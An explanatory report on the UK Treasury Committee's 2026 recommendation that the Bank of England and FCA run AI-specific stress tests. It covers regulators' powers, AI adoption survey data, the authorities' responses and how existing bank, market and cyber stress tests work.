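# The UK Treasury Committee's January 2026 call for AI stress tests in finance

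## Who oversees UK finance, and how far it uses AI

On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons published the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, and the public bodies linked to it. It concluded that the authorities were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance, and told two of them, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to run AI-specific stress tests. A stress test works out how a severe but plausible event would affect a firm or the financial system.

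The weight of the Treasury Committee's call for AI stress tests depends on who can give orders to whom in UK financial regulation, and its urgency depends partly on how financial firms already use AI. The evidence on that use needs careful reading.

### Who can bind whom

HM Treasury's ministers propose the laws that give the financial regulators their powers, and the regulators must take account of the economic policy that ministers set out for them in writing. The Treasury does not supervise banks, but it decides which outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, count as "critical third parties". The regulators then oversee the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector.

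The Bank of England (the Bank) is the UK's central bank. It sets interest rates, lends to banks that run short of cash and oversees the main payment and clearing systems. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The PRA focuses on whether these firms can survive losses and disruption. It can write rules for them, make them hold more capital, restrict their business and fine them.

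The FCA is a separate body funded by fees from financial firms. It protects consumers and the integrity of markets, and it too can make rules, fine firms and withdraw their permission to do business. High-street banks answer to both regulators, but most asset managers, hedge funds and brokers answer only to the FCA. A test of how AI might behave in markets would therefore need to involve the FCA as well as the Bank.

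The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) has authority over the two regulators for some purposes. It is a committee of the Bank, set up after the 2008 crisis to look for risks to the whole financial system. The Governor of the Bank chairs it, the head of the FCA is a member, and a Treasury official attends without a vote. The FPC can give the PRA and the FCA binding directions, but only on the use of tools that Parliament has approved, which concern matters such as capital, leverage and mortgage lending. On anything else it makes recommendations, which the PRA and the FCA must either follow or explain publicly why they will not. The FPC can also make recommendations to HM Treasury, but it cannot direct ministers. If the FPC wanted firms to test their AI systems, it would probably have to recommend the test rather than order it.

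The Treasury Committee cannot order the Bank or the FCA to run stress tests. As a select committee, it can call witnesses, ask for documents and publish its views, and by convention the government replies to its reports within about two months. The Bank and the FCA were free to reject the call for stress tests, but they would have to explain their decision to MPs, who would question them again.

### Existing rules, and the risk they may miss

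When the committee reported, the UK had no financial regulation written specifically for AI, and the regulators applied the rules they already had. If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, for example, the PRA expects it to check and monitor that model as it would any other model that matters to its business. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires the bank to aim for good outcomes for its retail customers, however it makes its decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive is responsible for the part of the bank that uses the model. David Geale, who heads the FCA's work on payments and digital finance, told MPs that such executives should be able to show that they understand and control the risks in their area, and that this required no new senior role, according to a summary of the report by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. Both regulators thought the existing framework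 gave enough protection, according to the same summary. They described their approach as reactive, meaning that they would deal with the effects of AI as these arose.

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the government's website in July, records strong support among firms for rules based on outcomes rather than technology. The same firms also kept asking how those general rules apply to actual uses of AI, and the FCA has since tried to answer them. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, and in November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on what it expects of those who develop and deploy AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as placing trades or payments, with limited human intervention. The FCA also plans a framework covering agents' identity,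 delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

Most of these rules apply to firms individually. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide services the economy needs, such as payments, loans and insurance. It can build up even when each firm behaves sensibly. In September 2022, for example, the price of British government bonds fell sharply, and many pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds suddenly had to find cash for their lenders, as their contracts required. They sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for cash and more sales. The Bank ended this cycle by buying about £19 billion of bonds.

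A supervisor who had checked any one of those funds on its own might have found little wrong. System-wide stress tests are meant to find the risks that such checks can miss. Because of these risks, the argument that existing rules are enough is stronger for consumer harm than for financial stability.

### The inquiry

The committee opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow, it received 84 written submissions, along with correspondence from six large AI and cloud providers. In the Treasury Committee's public record of the inquiry, *AI in financial services* (2025), the letters to the providers are dated 17 September 2025 and their replies 9 October.

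The Treasury Committee held four oral evidence sessions. Its *Oral evidence* (2025) for 7 May lists witnesses from three trade bodies: Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance, which represents banks and payment firms; David Otudeko of the Association of British Insurers; and Amandeep Luther of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe. Its *Oral evidence* (2025) for 24 June lists three academics: Sandra Wachter, who works on technology and regulation at Oxford; Galina Andreeva, who directs a credit research centre at Edinburgh; and Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Witnesses from the authorities, including Geale, appeared at the later sessions. Through October and November, the committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, also exchanged letters with the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for financial services.

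Much of the committee's evidence was about consumers: automated lending and insurance decisions that nobody can explain, finely tailored products that leave some customers out, poor financial advice from AI search tools, and fraud. The evidence on financial stability was about cyber attacks, dependence on foreign technology companies, and trading systems that all move the same way. The Bank responded to the report in a letter of 16 March 2026, and the committee published the official responses together on 16 April.

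### What the two surveys counted

Most information about AI in UK finance comes from surveys that the Bank of England and the FCA run jointly. The committee had the third, the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), in which 75% of firms said they used AI and another 10% said they planned to within three years.

That figure is based on 118 responses, almost three quarters of which came from UK banks (50), insurers (19) and international banks (18). The share of firms using AI ranged from 95% of insurers to 57% of firms that provide market infrastructure, such as exchanges. The survey defined AI broadly, roughly as machines doing tasks of learning, deciding and problem-solving that used to need human intelligence, so it included techniques that banks had used for years. The most common type of model, at 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many small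 decision trees to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will default. Foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, made up 17%.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026, nine months after the committee's report. The table compares some of its results with those from 2024. The 2026 figures are taken from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

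| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 (105 completed the full version) |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems in operations and IT | about 22% | about 31% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rated high materiality | 16% | about 7% |
| Share of AI systems that came mainly from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |

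"Materiality" here is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters, based on factors such as the number of customers it affects and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. The share of systems rated high-materiality fell from 16% to 7%, but their absolute number rose, according to Wraight's account, so the total number of reported systems must have roughly doubled or more. Firms have added many minor tools and some important ones. The minor tools are also of a new kind, since generative AI, which produces text, code or images, now accounts for 56% of all systems. A bank that said it "uses AI" in 2026 therefore probably meant something different from one that said so two years earlier.

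The regulators themselves warned that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years.

### What firms mean by an agent

The questions about agents went only to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within a year. The Bank and the FCA split the agents by how much they may do without a person:

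- 80% of the firms had agents for decision support. Such an agent might collect a borrower's documents and draft a recommendation for a loan officer, who decides.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within rules fixed in advance, for instance closing a routine alert when it meets written conditions.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which act on their own but need a person's approval for certain steps.
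- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

The percentages, equal to about 84, 48, 23 and 2 firms, add up to 150 because a firm with several kinds of agent counts under each. The first percentage, 80%, is also the share of firms with any agent, so nearly every firm that has agents has some that only advise. It is debatable whether these should be called agents, and a headline that 80% of firms have deployed agents may overstate adoption. The most common types were office productivity and coding agents. Only 16% of the firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% had agents, or planned to have them within the coming year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

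The 2% with broad autonomy is a share of firms, while the 2% in the 2024 survey was the share of AI uses in which a system made decisions fully autonomously, so the matching figures don't show that nothing has changed. A firm with one autonomous agent among five hundred systems would count fully towards the share of firms but barely affect the share of uses.

### What a count of firms leaves out

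The percentage counts each firm once, whether it is a global bank or a small credit broker. Wraight notes that almost half the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most held 43% of all systems. In 2024 the median firm had nine uses of AI, against 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international ones, so the heaviest users are probably also among the largest institutions. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be negligible or very important for systemic risk, depending on factors the percentage does not measure: how large the firms are, what the agents handle and whether other firms would react in the same way.

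Among respondents, 77% claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% claimed it of systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. According to DIGIT, 94% of full-survey firms had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews. The second figure is probably the better guide to how much control firms have, because writing a policy is easier than running a monitoring system.

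The 2026 survey was voluntary, and firms interested in AI may well be more likely to respond. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) urged all firms to complete it before it closed on 31 July. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants, not about the whole sector.

A government survey from early 2025 put the share of financial and real estate firms using AI at 21%. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* prints this figure close to the 75% from the Bank and the FCA, but the two do not really contradict each other, because the samples differ. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, describes the second round of the government research, which consisted of 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses across the whole economy. Most businesses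 are small, and in the first round large firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The government's category also includes estate agents, which makes it less representative of banking. The regulators' sample is more useful for judging systemic risk, since trouble at a large bank can spread much further than trouble at a small broker, but its 86% is not the share of all UK financial firms.

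## What the committee concluded and what it asked for

The Treasury Committee's case for AI stress tests begins with the wide use of AI in UK finance. The committee did not number the steps of its argument, but they run roughly as follows:

1. UK financial firms already use AI widely.
2. This use creates serious risks to consumers and to financial stability.
3. The authorities' existing monitoring and tests do not cover those risks directly.
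4. The Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury are therefore doing too little.

The evidence behind these steps is mostly written submissions and what witnesses told MPs. The committee did no modelling, so it could argue that a risk was plausible but could not estimate how likely it was or how much damage it would do.

### The evidence for each step

The committee based its claim about wide use on the 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, in which three-quarters of the responding firms used AI. That figure is not in dispute, but a firm counts as a user whether its AI sorts post or prices mortgages, so wide use does not by itself mean large risks. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms did not appear to have adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic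 risk. She added that the risks were likely to grow, potentially rapidly, because firms intended to use more advanced AI. The survey of October 2026 fits both parts of her assessment, because most of the firms asked about agents had them but few let them trade or make payments.

There is better evidence of risks to consumers than of risks to the financial system. Harm to individual customers can leave traces, such as refused applications, complaints and fraud losses. AI has not yet caused a systemic failure in UK finance, so witnesses could only reason about how it might. The committee picked out three ways it could happen: cyber attacks that AI makes easier, dependence on a few US technology companies, and herding, in which many market participants buy or sell the same assets at once.

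The evidence for these three is uneven. In October 2025, during the inquiry, an outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services disrupted several UK banks. It gave MPs a real example of what happens when many firms lose the same supplier, though AI did not cause it. Cyber attacks on financial firms are common, with or without AI. Herding by AI systems is the most speculative of the three, and Breeden wrote that the Bank was still trying to understand what conditions might lead trading agents to behave alike.

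The third premise, that existing work does not cover these risks directly, is easier to check. Breeden's reply largely supports it, since she described AI scenarios that the Bank was developing but no completed AI stress test. However, some AI-specific test material did exist before the committee reported, though it was for firms to use themselves. In autumn 2025, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank co-chairs and which brings together authorities and industry, published two "severe-but-plausible" cyber scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies.

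The word "directly" also matters, because a test of how banks would cope with a sudden fall in bond prices would measure some of the damage even if AI caused the fall. The committee's premise holds if a test must start from a scenario in which AI causes the shock, but it is weaker if a general test would reveal the same losses.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the authorities should test for a risk before they have evidence that it has become large. The best argument for testing early is that, by the Bank's own assessment, the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took about 17 months from launch to final report, so a test that starts only once the danger is visible could easily finish too late.

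The main objection is that a large AI stress test would take up staff at the Bank and at every firm involved. A scenario built around today's AI may also be out of date before the results appear. Because the committee proposed no design, nobody could say how much staff time a test would need.

### The FPC's list and the committee's

In April 2025, nine months before the committee reported, the FPC set out its view of how AI in finance could threaten stability and named four areas to watch. Breeden repeats these areas in her letter, and the committee's three mechanisms match three of them.

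| The FPC's area of focus | In the committee's account |
|---|---|
| AI in banks' and insurers' core financial decisions | Covered as a risk to consumers, not as a risk to stability |
| AI in financial markets | Herding |
| Operational risks from AI service providers | Reliance on a few US technology companies |
| The changing threat of cyber attacks | Cyber attacks that AI makes easier |

The overlap suggests that the committee's main contribution on stability was pressure to act, since the FPC had already identified the risks.

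The omission in the first row matters because the committee heard mainly about how automated lending and insurance affect customers, while the threat to stability comes from the risks to lenders. If several large banks judge borrowers with similar models, all trained on data from years with few defaults, each bank might lend too cheaply to the same kinds of customer. The loans would look safe while defaults stayed low, but in a recession the banks would make losses at the same time.

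A test of market shocks could miss this because the weakness would be in loans that banks had made over several years, not in how their traders reacted to a shock. The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA set up in May 2025 to gather views from industry and other experts, has been looking at the effects of AI's growing use in credit risk assessment and trading. But a test based only on the committee's three mechanisms would leave out one of the main ways in which AI could weaken a bank.

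Neither list includes a fall in the price of AI companies. The FPC first raised that possibility in October 2025. Breeden deals with it separately because it could hurt banks and investors that don't use AI.

### The committee's words and the chair's

Press coverage has confused the committee's conclusions with its chair's remarks. The committee concluded that the three authorities were "exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm", as quoted in City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*.

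Dame Meg Hillier went further than the committee in a City AM article, writing that she did not feel confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident. Reuters' *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) correctly attributed this view to a statement by Hillier, but Computer Weekly attributed it to the report.

A select committee's report has the agreement of MPs from several parties, while a statement by the chair gives only her own view. The two claims also mean different things. A bank can be exposed to cyber attacks every day and still be well prepared for them, so evidence of exposure does not show that the system is unprepared.

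A second confusion arose in April 2026, when Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* attributed a full quoted sentence to the MPs. According to the sentence, the public and the finance system face "potential serious harm" because regulators are "not doing enough". The sentence does not appear in the report. It closely follows the opening of the magazine's own January article, which put only those two phrases in quotation marks.

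### One sentence on stress tests

The committee's main recommendations included that the FCA publish guidance on AI and that HM Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, both by the end of 2026. It set no deadline for the stress tests. That recommendation is a single sentence, which Breeden quotes in her letter: "To build firms' readiness for AI-driven market shocks", the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing".

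The committee did not specify which firms should take part, what should go wrong in the scenario, or what the authorities should do with the results. This left the Bank and the FCA free to design something useful. But the recommendation is hard to enforce, even through public criticism, because almost any exercise involving AI could count as compliance and there is no deadline.

The stated purpose narrows the tests' scope a little. An "AI-driven market shock" most naturally means herding, perhaps set off by bad news or by a false signal that many systems read in the same way. A bank's loss of its cloud provider for a week fits the phrase less well, because it is an operational problem that may never affect markets. The wording therefore directs the tests towards herding, the mechanism with the least evidence behind it. That is defensible, since simulation is one of the few ways to study an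 event with no past cases. But such a test would at first be an experiment and only later help firms prepare, because they cannot prepare well for a shock that nobody yet understands.

The committee's recommendation named the Bank of England as a whole, not just the PRA, and the Bank can also run the system-wide exercises that a test of herding would need. A February 2026 note by the law firm HFW described the recommendation more narrowly, as addressed to the FCA and the PRA.

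The Bank had seen merit in AI-related stress tests for at least 15 months when the committee recommended them. Breeden's letter cites a speech she gave in October 2024 and the evidence that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, gave to the committee's inquiry, both of which discuss the possible value of such tests. The FPC had also said in April 2025 that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable tools for understanding AI.

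Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable and described work in progress, including AI scenarios for the Bank's wider stress tests and simulations of trading agents. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test. The FCA's position is less clear. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists the main points of its reply, including innovation services, a review of retail finance and cyber resilience, but the list contains no answer on stress tests.

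### Did the authorities "wait and see"?

The committee applied the phrase "wait and see" to all three authorities, meaning that they were holding off from acting until evidence showed that action was needed. All three rejected the label in replies that the committee published on 16 April 2026, according to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026).

Much of the dispute turns on what counts as action. An authority can do at least four things about a new technology:

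- **Monitoring:** find out how firms use it and what might go wrong.
- **Guidance:** explain what the existing rules require of firms that use it.
- **Testing:** work out how firms or the system would cope if something did go wrong.
- **Intervention:** change what firms or their suppliers must do, for instance through new rules, limits or formal oversight.

The Bank's record is strongest on monitoring, so the charge of "wait and see" is unfair if it means inattention. Besides the survey and the AI Consortium, Breeden lists three roundtables in late 2025, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. The Bank also talks to market participants it does not regulate, and works with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, on the risks AI agents could pose to financial stability. In April 2026 the FPC asked the Bank and the FCA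 for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Yet monitoring is part of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden's closing defence is that the Bank has "invested heavily in analysing" the risks, but an authority can analyse a risk for years without reducing it.

Regulators have also issued a fair amount of guidance. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a discussion paper on how their rules applied to AI, and many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using it safely. Some suggested that regularly updated guidance or examples of best practice would help, because the technology was changing so fast. In 2023 the PRA set out principles for how banks should manage the risk of errors in their models. These apply to any technology but include points written with AI in mind. In 2024 the FCA published its own account of how its rules apply to AI. In October 2025 the PRA held two sessions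 with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms it supervises, on topics such as explaining a model's outputs and having the model independently checked.

Breeden notes that industry has welcomed this approach. HFW also notes that the "wait and see" criticism was partly at odds with the views of industry bodies, and that firms' existing duties apply whether or not AI makes the decision. The point about existing duties is a good answer to the worry that a bank could escape responsibility by blaming its software. Industry approval is weaker evidence, because firms pay for stricter rules directly but bear only part of the cost of a financial crisis, so they would probably prefer light rules even if these left the system exposed.

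The committee had the better case on testing when it reported. The Bank had spoken of the value of AI-related tests, but in its April 2026 reply it still described most of them as future work. The FCA mentioned a different kind of test in its reply. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and computing power to try out AI products, and its AI Live Testing service also focuses on firms' own uses of AI. These services may show that one firm's chatbot gives bad advice, but they are not designed to show what happens when fifty firms' trading systems all react to the same news.

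In April 2026 the UK still had no AI-specific rules for financial firms, and HM Treasury had not designated any critical third parties. The PRA had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for the year, which means firms face closer questioning but no new obligations. Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified". That is a wait-and-see approach to intervention, in the ordinary sense that the Bank will act once the evidence is good enough.

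This may still be the right policy. A rule written too early can forbid harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and the Bank has a duty to support innovation and growth as well as stability. But the policy depends on monitoring that gives warning in time, and a survey every two years can miss a technology that spreads within a year. More frequent conversations with firms help, but herding does not show up in any single firm's answers, because it comes from firms reacting to one another. Risks that firms' answers cannot reveal have to be found by testing, so an authority that delays testing also delays the evidence it says it will act on.

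HM Treasury's reply offered the least action. As Wiles summarises it, the reply supported safe adoption but not adoption "at any cost", and it disputed that the overall framework was ineffective. Lucy Rigby, then Economic Secretary to the Treasury, gave a parliamentary answer on the day the replies came out, *Financial Markets* (2026), in which she pointed to the FPC as the body that identifies systemic risks and acts to reduce them. That describes the FPC's role correctly, but only HM Treasury can designate a critical third party, and Rigby told the committee that she expected to make the first decisions during 2026.

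The committee had described all three authorities in the same way, but three months later Hillier distinguished between them. According to Computer Weekly, she said that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury over designation.

### The guidance from the FCA

The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how far senior managers are accountable for harm it causes. Burges Salmon, a law firm, noted the committee's concern that regulators' expectations of those managers were unclear. A manager who does not know how much checking is enough may avoid a useful system or approve a poor one.

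The FCA replied that its approach to AI had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because the technology was changing so much, but it also promised to share examples of best practice. In June Alex Smith, its head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wrote that these would appear later in the year and needed to draw on the latest examples from industry (FOW, 2026). The FCA would keep setting principles rather than detailed rules.

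The FCA was also conducting a longer-term study, the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services into the 2030s and beyond. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) covered its publication in early July. By October the FCA was incorporating six of the review's recommendations into existing work and planned to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA also urged AI providers to make clear the limits of the financial guidance their chatbots give.

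The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October 2026, more than two months before the committee's deadline. It drew them from its supervision of firms, its contacts with industry and its testing services, and updated the collection on 1 December. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reported that the collection included a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers. Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, highlighted its emphasis on consumer outcomes and resilience.

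Whether this meets the recommendation depends on what counts as guidance. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls it guidance and says it is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, which is close to what the committee wanted. The FCA itself classifies the document as "good and poor practice". Examples can show a manager what a careful firm does, but they are less useful to one whose case resembles none of them and who needs to know how much checking the rules require.

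In late November the FCA added its expectations on AI agents, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Many of the technology and social media companies are outside its normal supervision, so its expectations will carry less force with them than with a bank, which needs the FCA's permission to do business.

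## What an AI-specific stress test could mean

The Treasury Committee did not say what an AI-specific stress test would consist of, and UK authorities already use the term "stress test" for exercises that have little in common. One estimates how much the big banks would lose in a deep recession. Another simulates two weeks of stress in bond markets. In a third, firms plan how to keep operating when they can no longer trust their settlement records. AI could matter to each in a different way.

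### The parts of a stress test

Every stress test starts from a scenario, an account of something bad that might happen. It can be a set of numbers, such as a 28% fall in house prices, or a story about a hacked computer system. The designers do not claim the event is likely.

The designers then need to know how firms would behave. A lender facing that fall in house prices might cut back on new mortgages, sell bonds to raise cash or carry on as before. The designers can assume a response, estimate one with a model or ask the lender.

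Behaviour matters partly because its effects spread, as in 2022, when pension funds' bond sales led to more sales. A test of the whole system has to include these knock-on effects, which a test of one firm can leave out.

Lastly, someone has to use the result. A supervisor may make a weak bank hold more capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Other exercises have no pass mark and are meant to reveal weaknesses that firms and regulators can work on.

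### The bank capital stress test

The Bank of England uses this test to judge whether the largest lenders could absorb heavy losses and keep lending. Seven banking groups, which together account for 75% of lending by the UK banking system, took part in 2025. The scenario, which the Bank published that March, begins with geopolitical tensions that push up commodity prices and break up world trade. According to the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), gas prices quadruple and inflation rises sharply. The Bank's interest rate rises to 8%, the UK economy shrinks by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5% and house prices fall by 28%.

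The test covers five years. Each bank estimates its losses, and the Bank of England makes its own estimates. The results help the regulators decide how much capital banks should hold above the minimum. A bad result does not automatically raise a bank's requirement, because the PRA also considers how well the bank manages its risks.

The banks came through comfortably. Their main capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0% in the first year of the scenario, according to the Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*. For every £100 of assets, weighted by risk, they had £14.50 of the best-quality capital at the start and £11 at the lowest point. At that point they still had around £60 billion more than the regulatory minimum plus the extra layer that systemically important banks must hold, according to AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test*.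 The Bank did not tell any of the seven to raise more. But most of the margin came from capital that the banks held by choice, so the next result could be worse simply because they had decided to hold less.

The Bank could replace the gas shock with a recession that starts in the AI industry and leave the rest of the test much as it is, but it would learn less about the banks' own use of AI. If the banks' AI models underestimated the chance of default, and the banks also used those models to estimate their losses in the test, the estimates would be too low, and the Bank could find the mistake only by checking them against its own figures.

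### The first system-wide exercise

The Bank created the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) to show how banks and other firms affect one another, which a capital test is not designed to do. It launched the exercise in June 2023 and reported on it in November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses (which stand between the two sides of a trade).

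The Bank of England (2024) gave participants a scenario lasting ten working days, with a narrative for each day and the path of around 40 market variables. In it, geopolitical tensions suddenly escalate and a mid-sized hedge fund defaults. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rise by 1.15 percentage points, which means their prices fall. The extra yield that investors demand on safer sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 percentage points.

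In the first round, firms worked out how the shock would affect them and how they would respond. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of the whole market and looked for mismatches in what firms expected of one another. It then made the scenario more severe where the combined answers implied more stress, with a larger shock to corporate bonds and tighter borrowing conditions, and asked firms whether their response would change.

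Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover losses on a position. Their plans for raising cash and the banks' plans for lending each made sense alone but were incompatible. Many of the firms expected to raise extra cash through repo, which is short-term borrowing secured on bonds, but the banks said they would generally not lend more at the start of the shock, and some might not renew loans that were falling due.

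Sales and purchases of gilts roughly balanced, but the sterling corporate bond market went through what the Bank calls a "jump to illiquidity". Pension schemes and other firms wanted to sell quickly, banks would hold only a limited amount, and investors who might have bought at lower prices came in slowly. Prices therefore had to fall fast before sellers could find buyers. AI played no part in the scenario, but the finding is relevant to automated trading because much of the damage came from the speed of the sales.

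The Bank used the results to identify weak points, not to grade participants. The Pensions Regulator planned to look at how pension schemes behave in stressed markets. By January 2026 the Bank was preparing a second SWES, on private markets.

### The cyber tests

In its voluntary 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank asked providers and users of wholesale financial services to work out what would happen if an attack affected settlement, the step at which securities and money change hands. Firms tested a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one, and in each case they could not be sure that the transaction data were correct. They supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops.

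Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, reported that firms had mature recovery plans but that most did not fully understand how their own decisions could harm the wider system. Some would have stopped processing transactions altogether, because a partial service would make it harder to match up the records afterwards. Others thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting the most important payments first. The FCA replied that firms were more likely to breach those rules if they rigidly processed payments in order of arrival without regard to the wider effects.

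The decision to disconnect was just as awkward, because a firm that cuts its link to a compromised payment or settlement system protects itself and others from the attack but loses the workarounds that need the link. Participants acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than the FPC's limit for disruption. The FPC expects firms to be able to complete payments by the end of the day they are due.

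Capital is little help here, because a well-capitalised bank can still be unable to send a payment. Customers need cash to replace the money that has not arrived. The banks could lend it at first, but they did not know enough about their customers' needs to be sure of meeting them in a longer incident.

The Bank of England has since renamed this exercise the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST) and launched the next one in April 2026. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the exercise is exploratory, and the Bank invites systemic firms to take part in rotation.

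CBEST, which dates from 2014, is a staged attack on a single firm. Threat intelligence specialists identify who might plausibly attack the firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers. The testers use the firm's live systems, so the exercise also shows whether its staff detect the intrusion and can contain it. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) found passwords stored in plain text, administrators who could log in without a second check, and firms that spotted the testers but failed to contain them.

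A year later the weaknesses were much the same. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments and counts 469 successful tactics. Testers got in by exploiting unpatched systems, using credentials that staff kept in spreadsheets, and calling helpdesks that did little to check callers' identities. Each firm must then plan how to fix the weaknesses the testers found.

### Was any of this a test of AI?

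The Treasury Committee said that the authorities did not run AI-specific stress tests, but accepted that cyber tests covered AI risks indirectly. Both statements are fair, because the scenarios in the capital test and the SWES began with geopolitics, and the cyber test was about settlement data, regardless of the attacker's tools.

CBEST came closest. The Bank's 2025 review lists "AI-driven automation" among the techniques of the highly capable attackers that testers imitate, but it does not establish that testers used AI in any of the 13 assessments. CBEST still provides evidence about how firms would fare against AI-assisted attacks, because a stolen password gives the same access whether a person or an AI model wrote the email that obtained it. It provides much less evidence about attacks on AI. If a criminal tricked a bank's payment agent into sending money abroad, the weak point might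 be the agent itself, whereas the published findings are about passwords, networks and staff.

In the House of Commons transcript for 15 October 2025, the MP John Grady asked whether the authorities had done any contingency planning for an AI-driven market crash. Jonathan Hall of the FPC answered by describing the SWES, which he said "was not on AI". He said the Bank could in future apply an AI-driven scenario to that kind of test, "as these risks evolve and we are able to think of a scenario", and that this "could be pretty valuable". His answer implied that the Bank did not yet have a scenario to run.

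Hall described two ways in which AI trading could go wrong. In the first, a model works so well that most of the market adopts the same kind. Prices become very efficient, until a shock hits everyone who relies on that kind of model at the same time. He compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, in his view because its positions were far too large and not because its model had become wrong. In the second, firms adopt a model that looks good but has a flaw that appears only when conditions change.

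He suggested that managers deal with hidden flaws by examining their models closely and keeping an off switch. The dominance of one kind of model is harder to address, because the authorities have to watch the whole market.

### Four meanings of "AI-specific"

The committee's recommendation allows for at least four kinds of test. These categories are unofficial, and one exercise could combine several of them.

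**AI causes the shock.** Criminals might use AI to attack a settlement system, or a convincing AI-generated report that a large bank has failed might cause the bank's share price to fall. The Bank could add either event to an existing test by changing how the scenario begins. But if participants described how their managers would respond to the false report, the Bank might not learn whether the firms' own trading agents would have treated it as true and sold.

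**AI amplifies a shock from elsewhere.** The initial shock could be geopolitical, as in the first SWES, and AI would change what happens next. For example, ten funds might each decide to sell £200 million of corporate bonds in a market where buyers can absorb £500 million a day (these figures are invented). If the funds spread their sales evenly over five days, buyers can absorb the £400 million sold each day. If the funds' AI agents place all the orders on the first morning, buyers face £2 billion. Each fund would report the same total in both cases, so the test would have to record when the funds sell as well as how much. It would still miss problems that arise when markets are calm, such as a faulty update to an AI fraud-check model, used by several banks, that blocks thousands of genuine payments.

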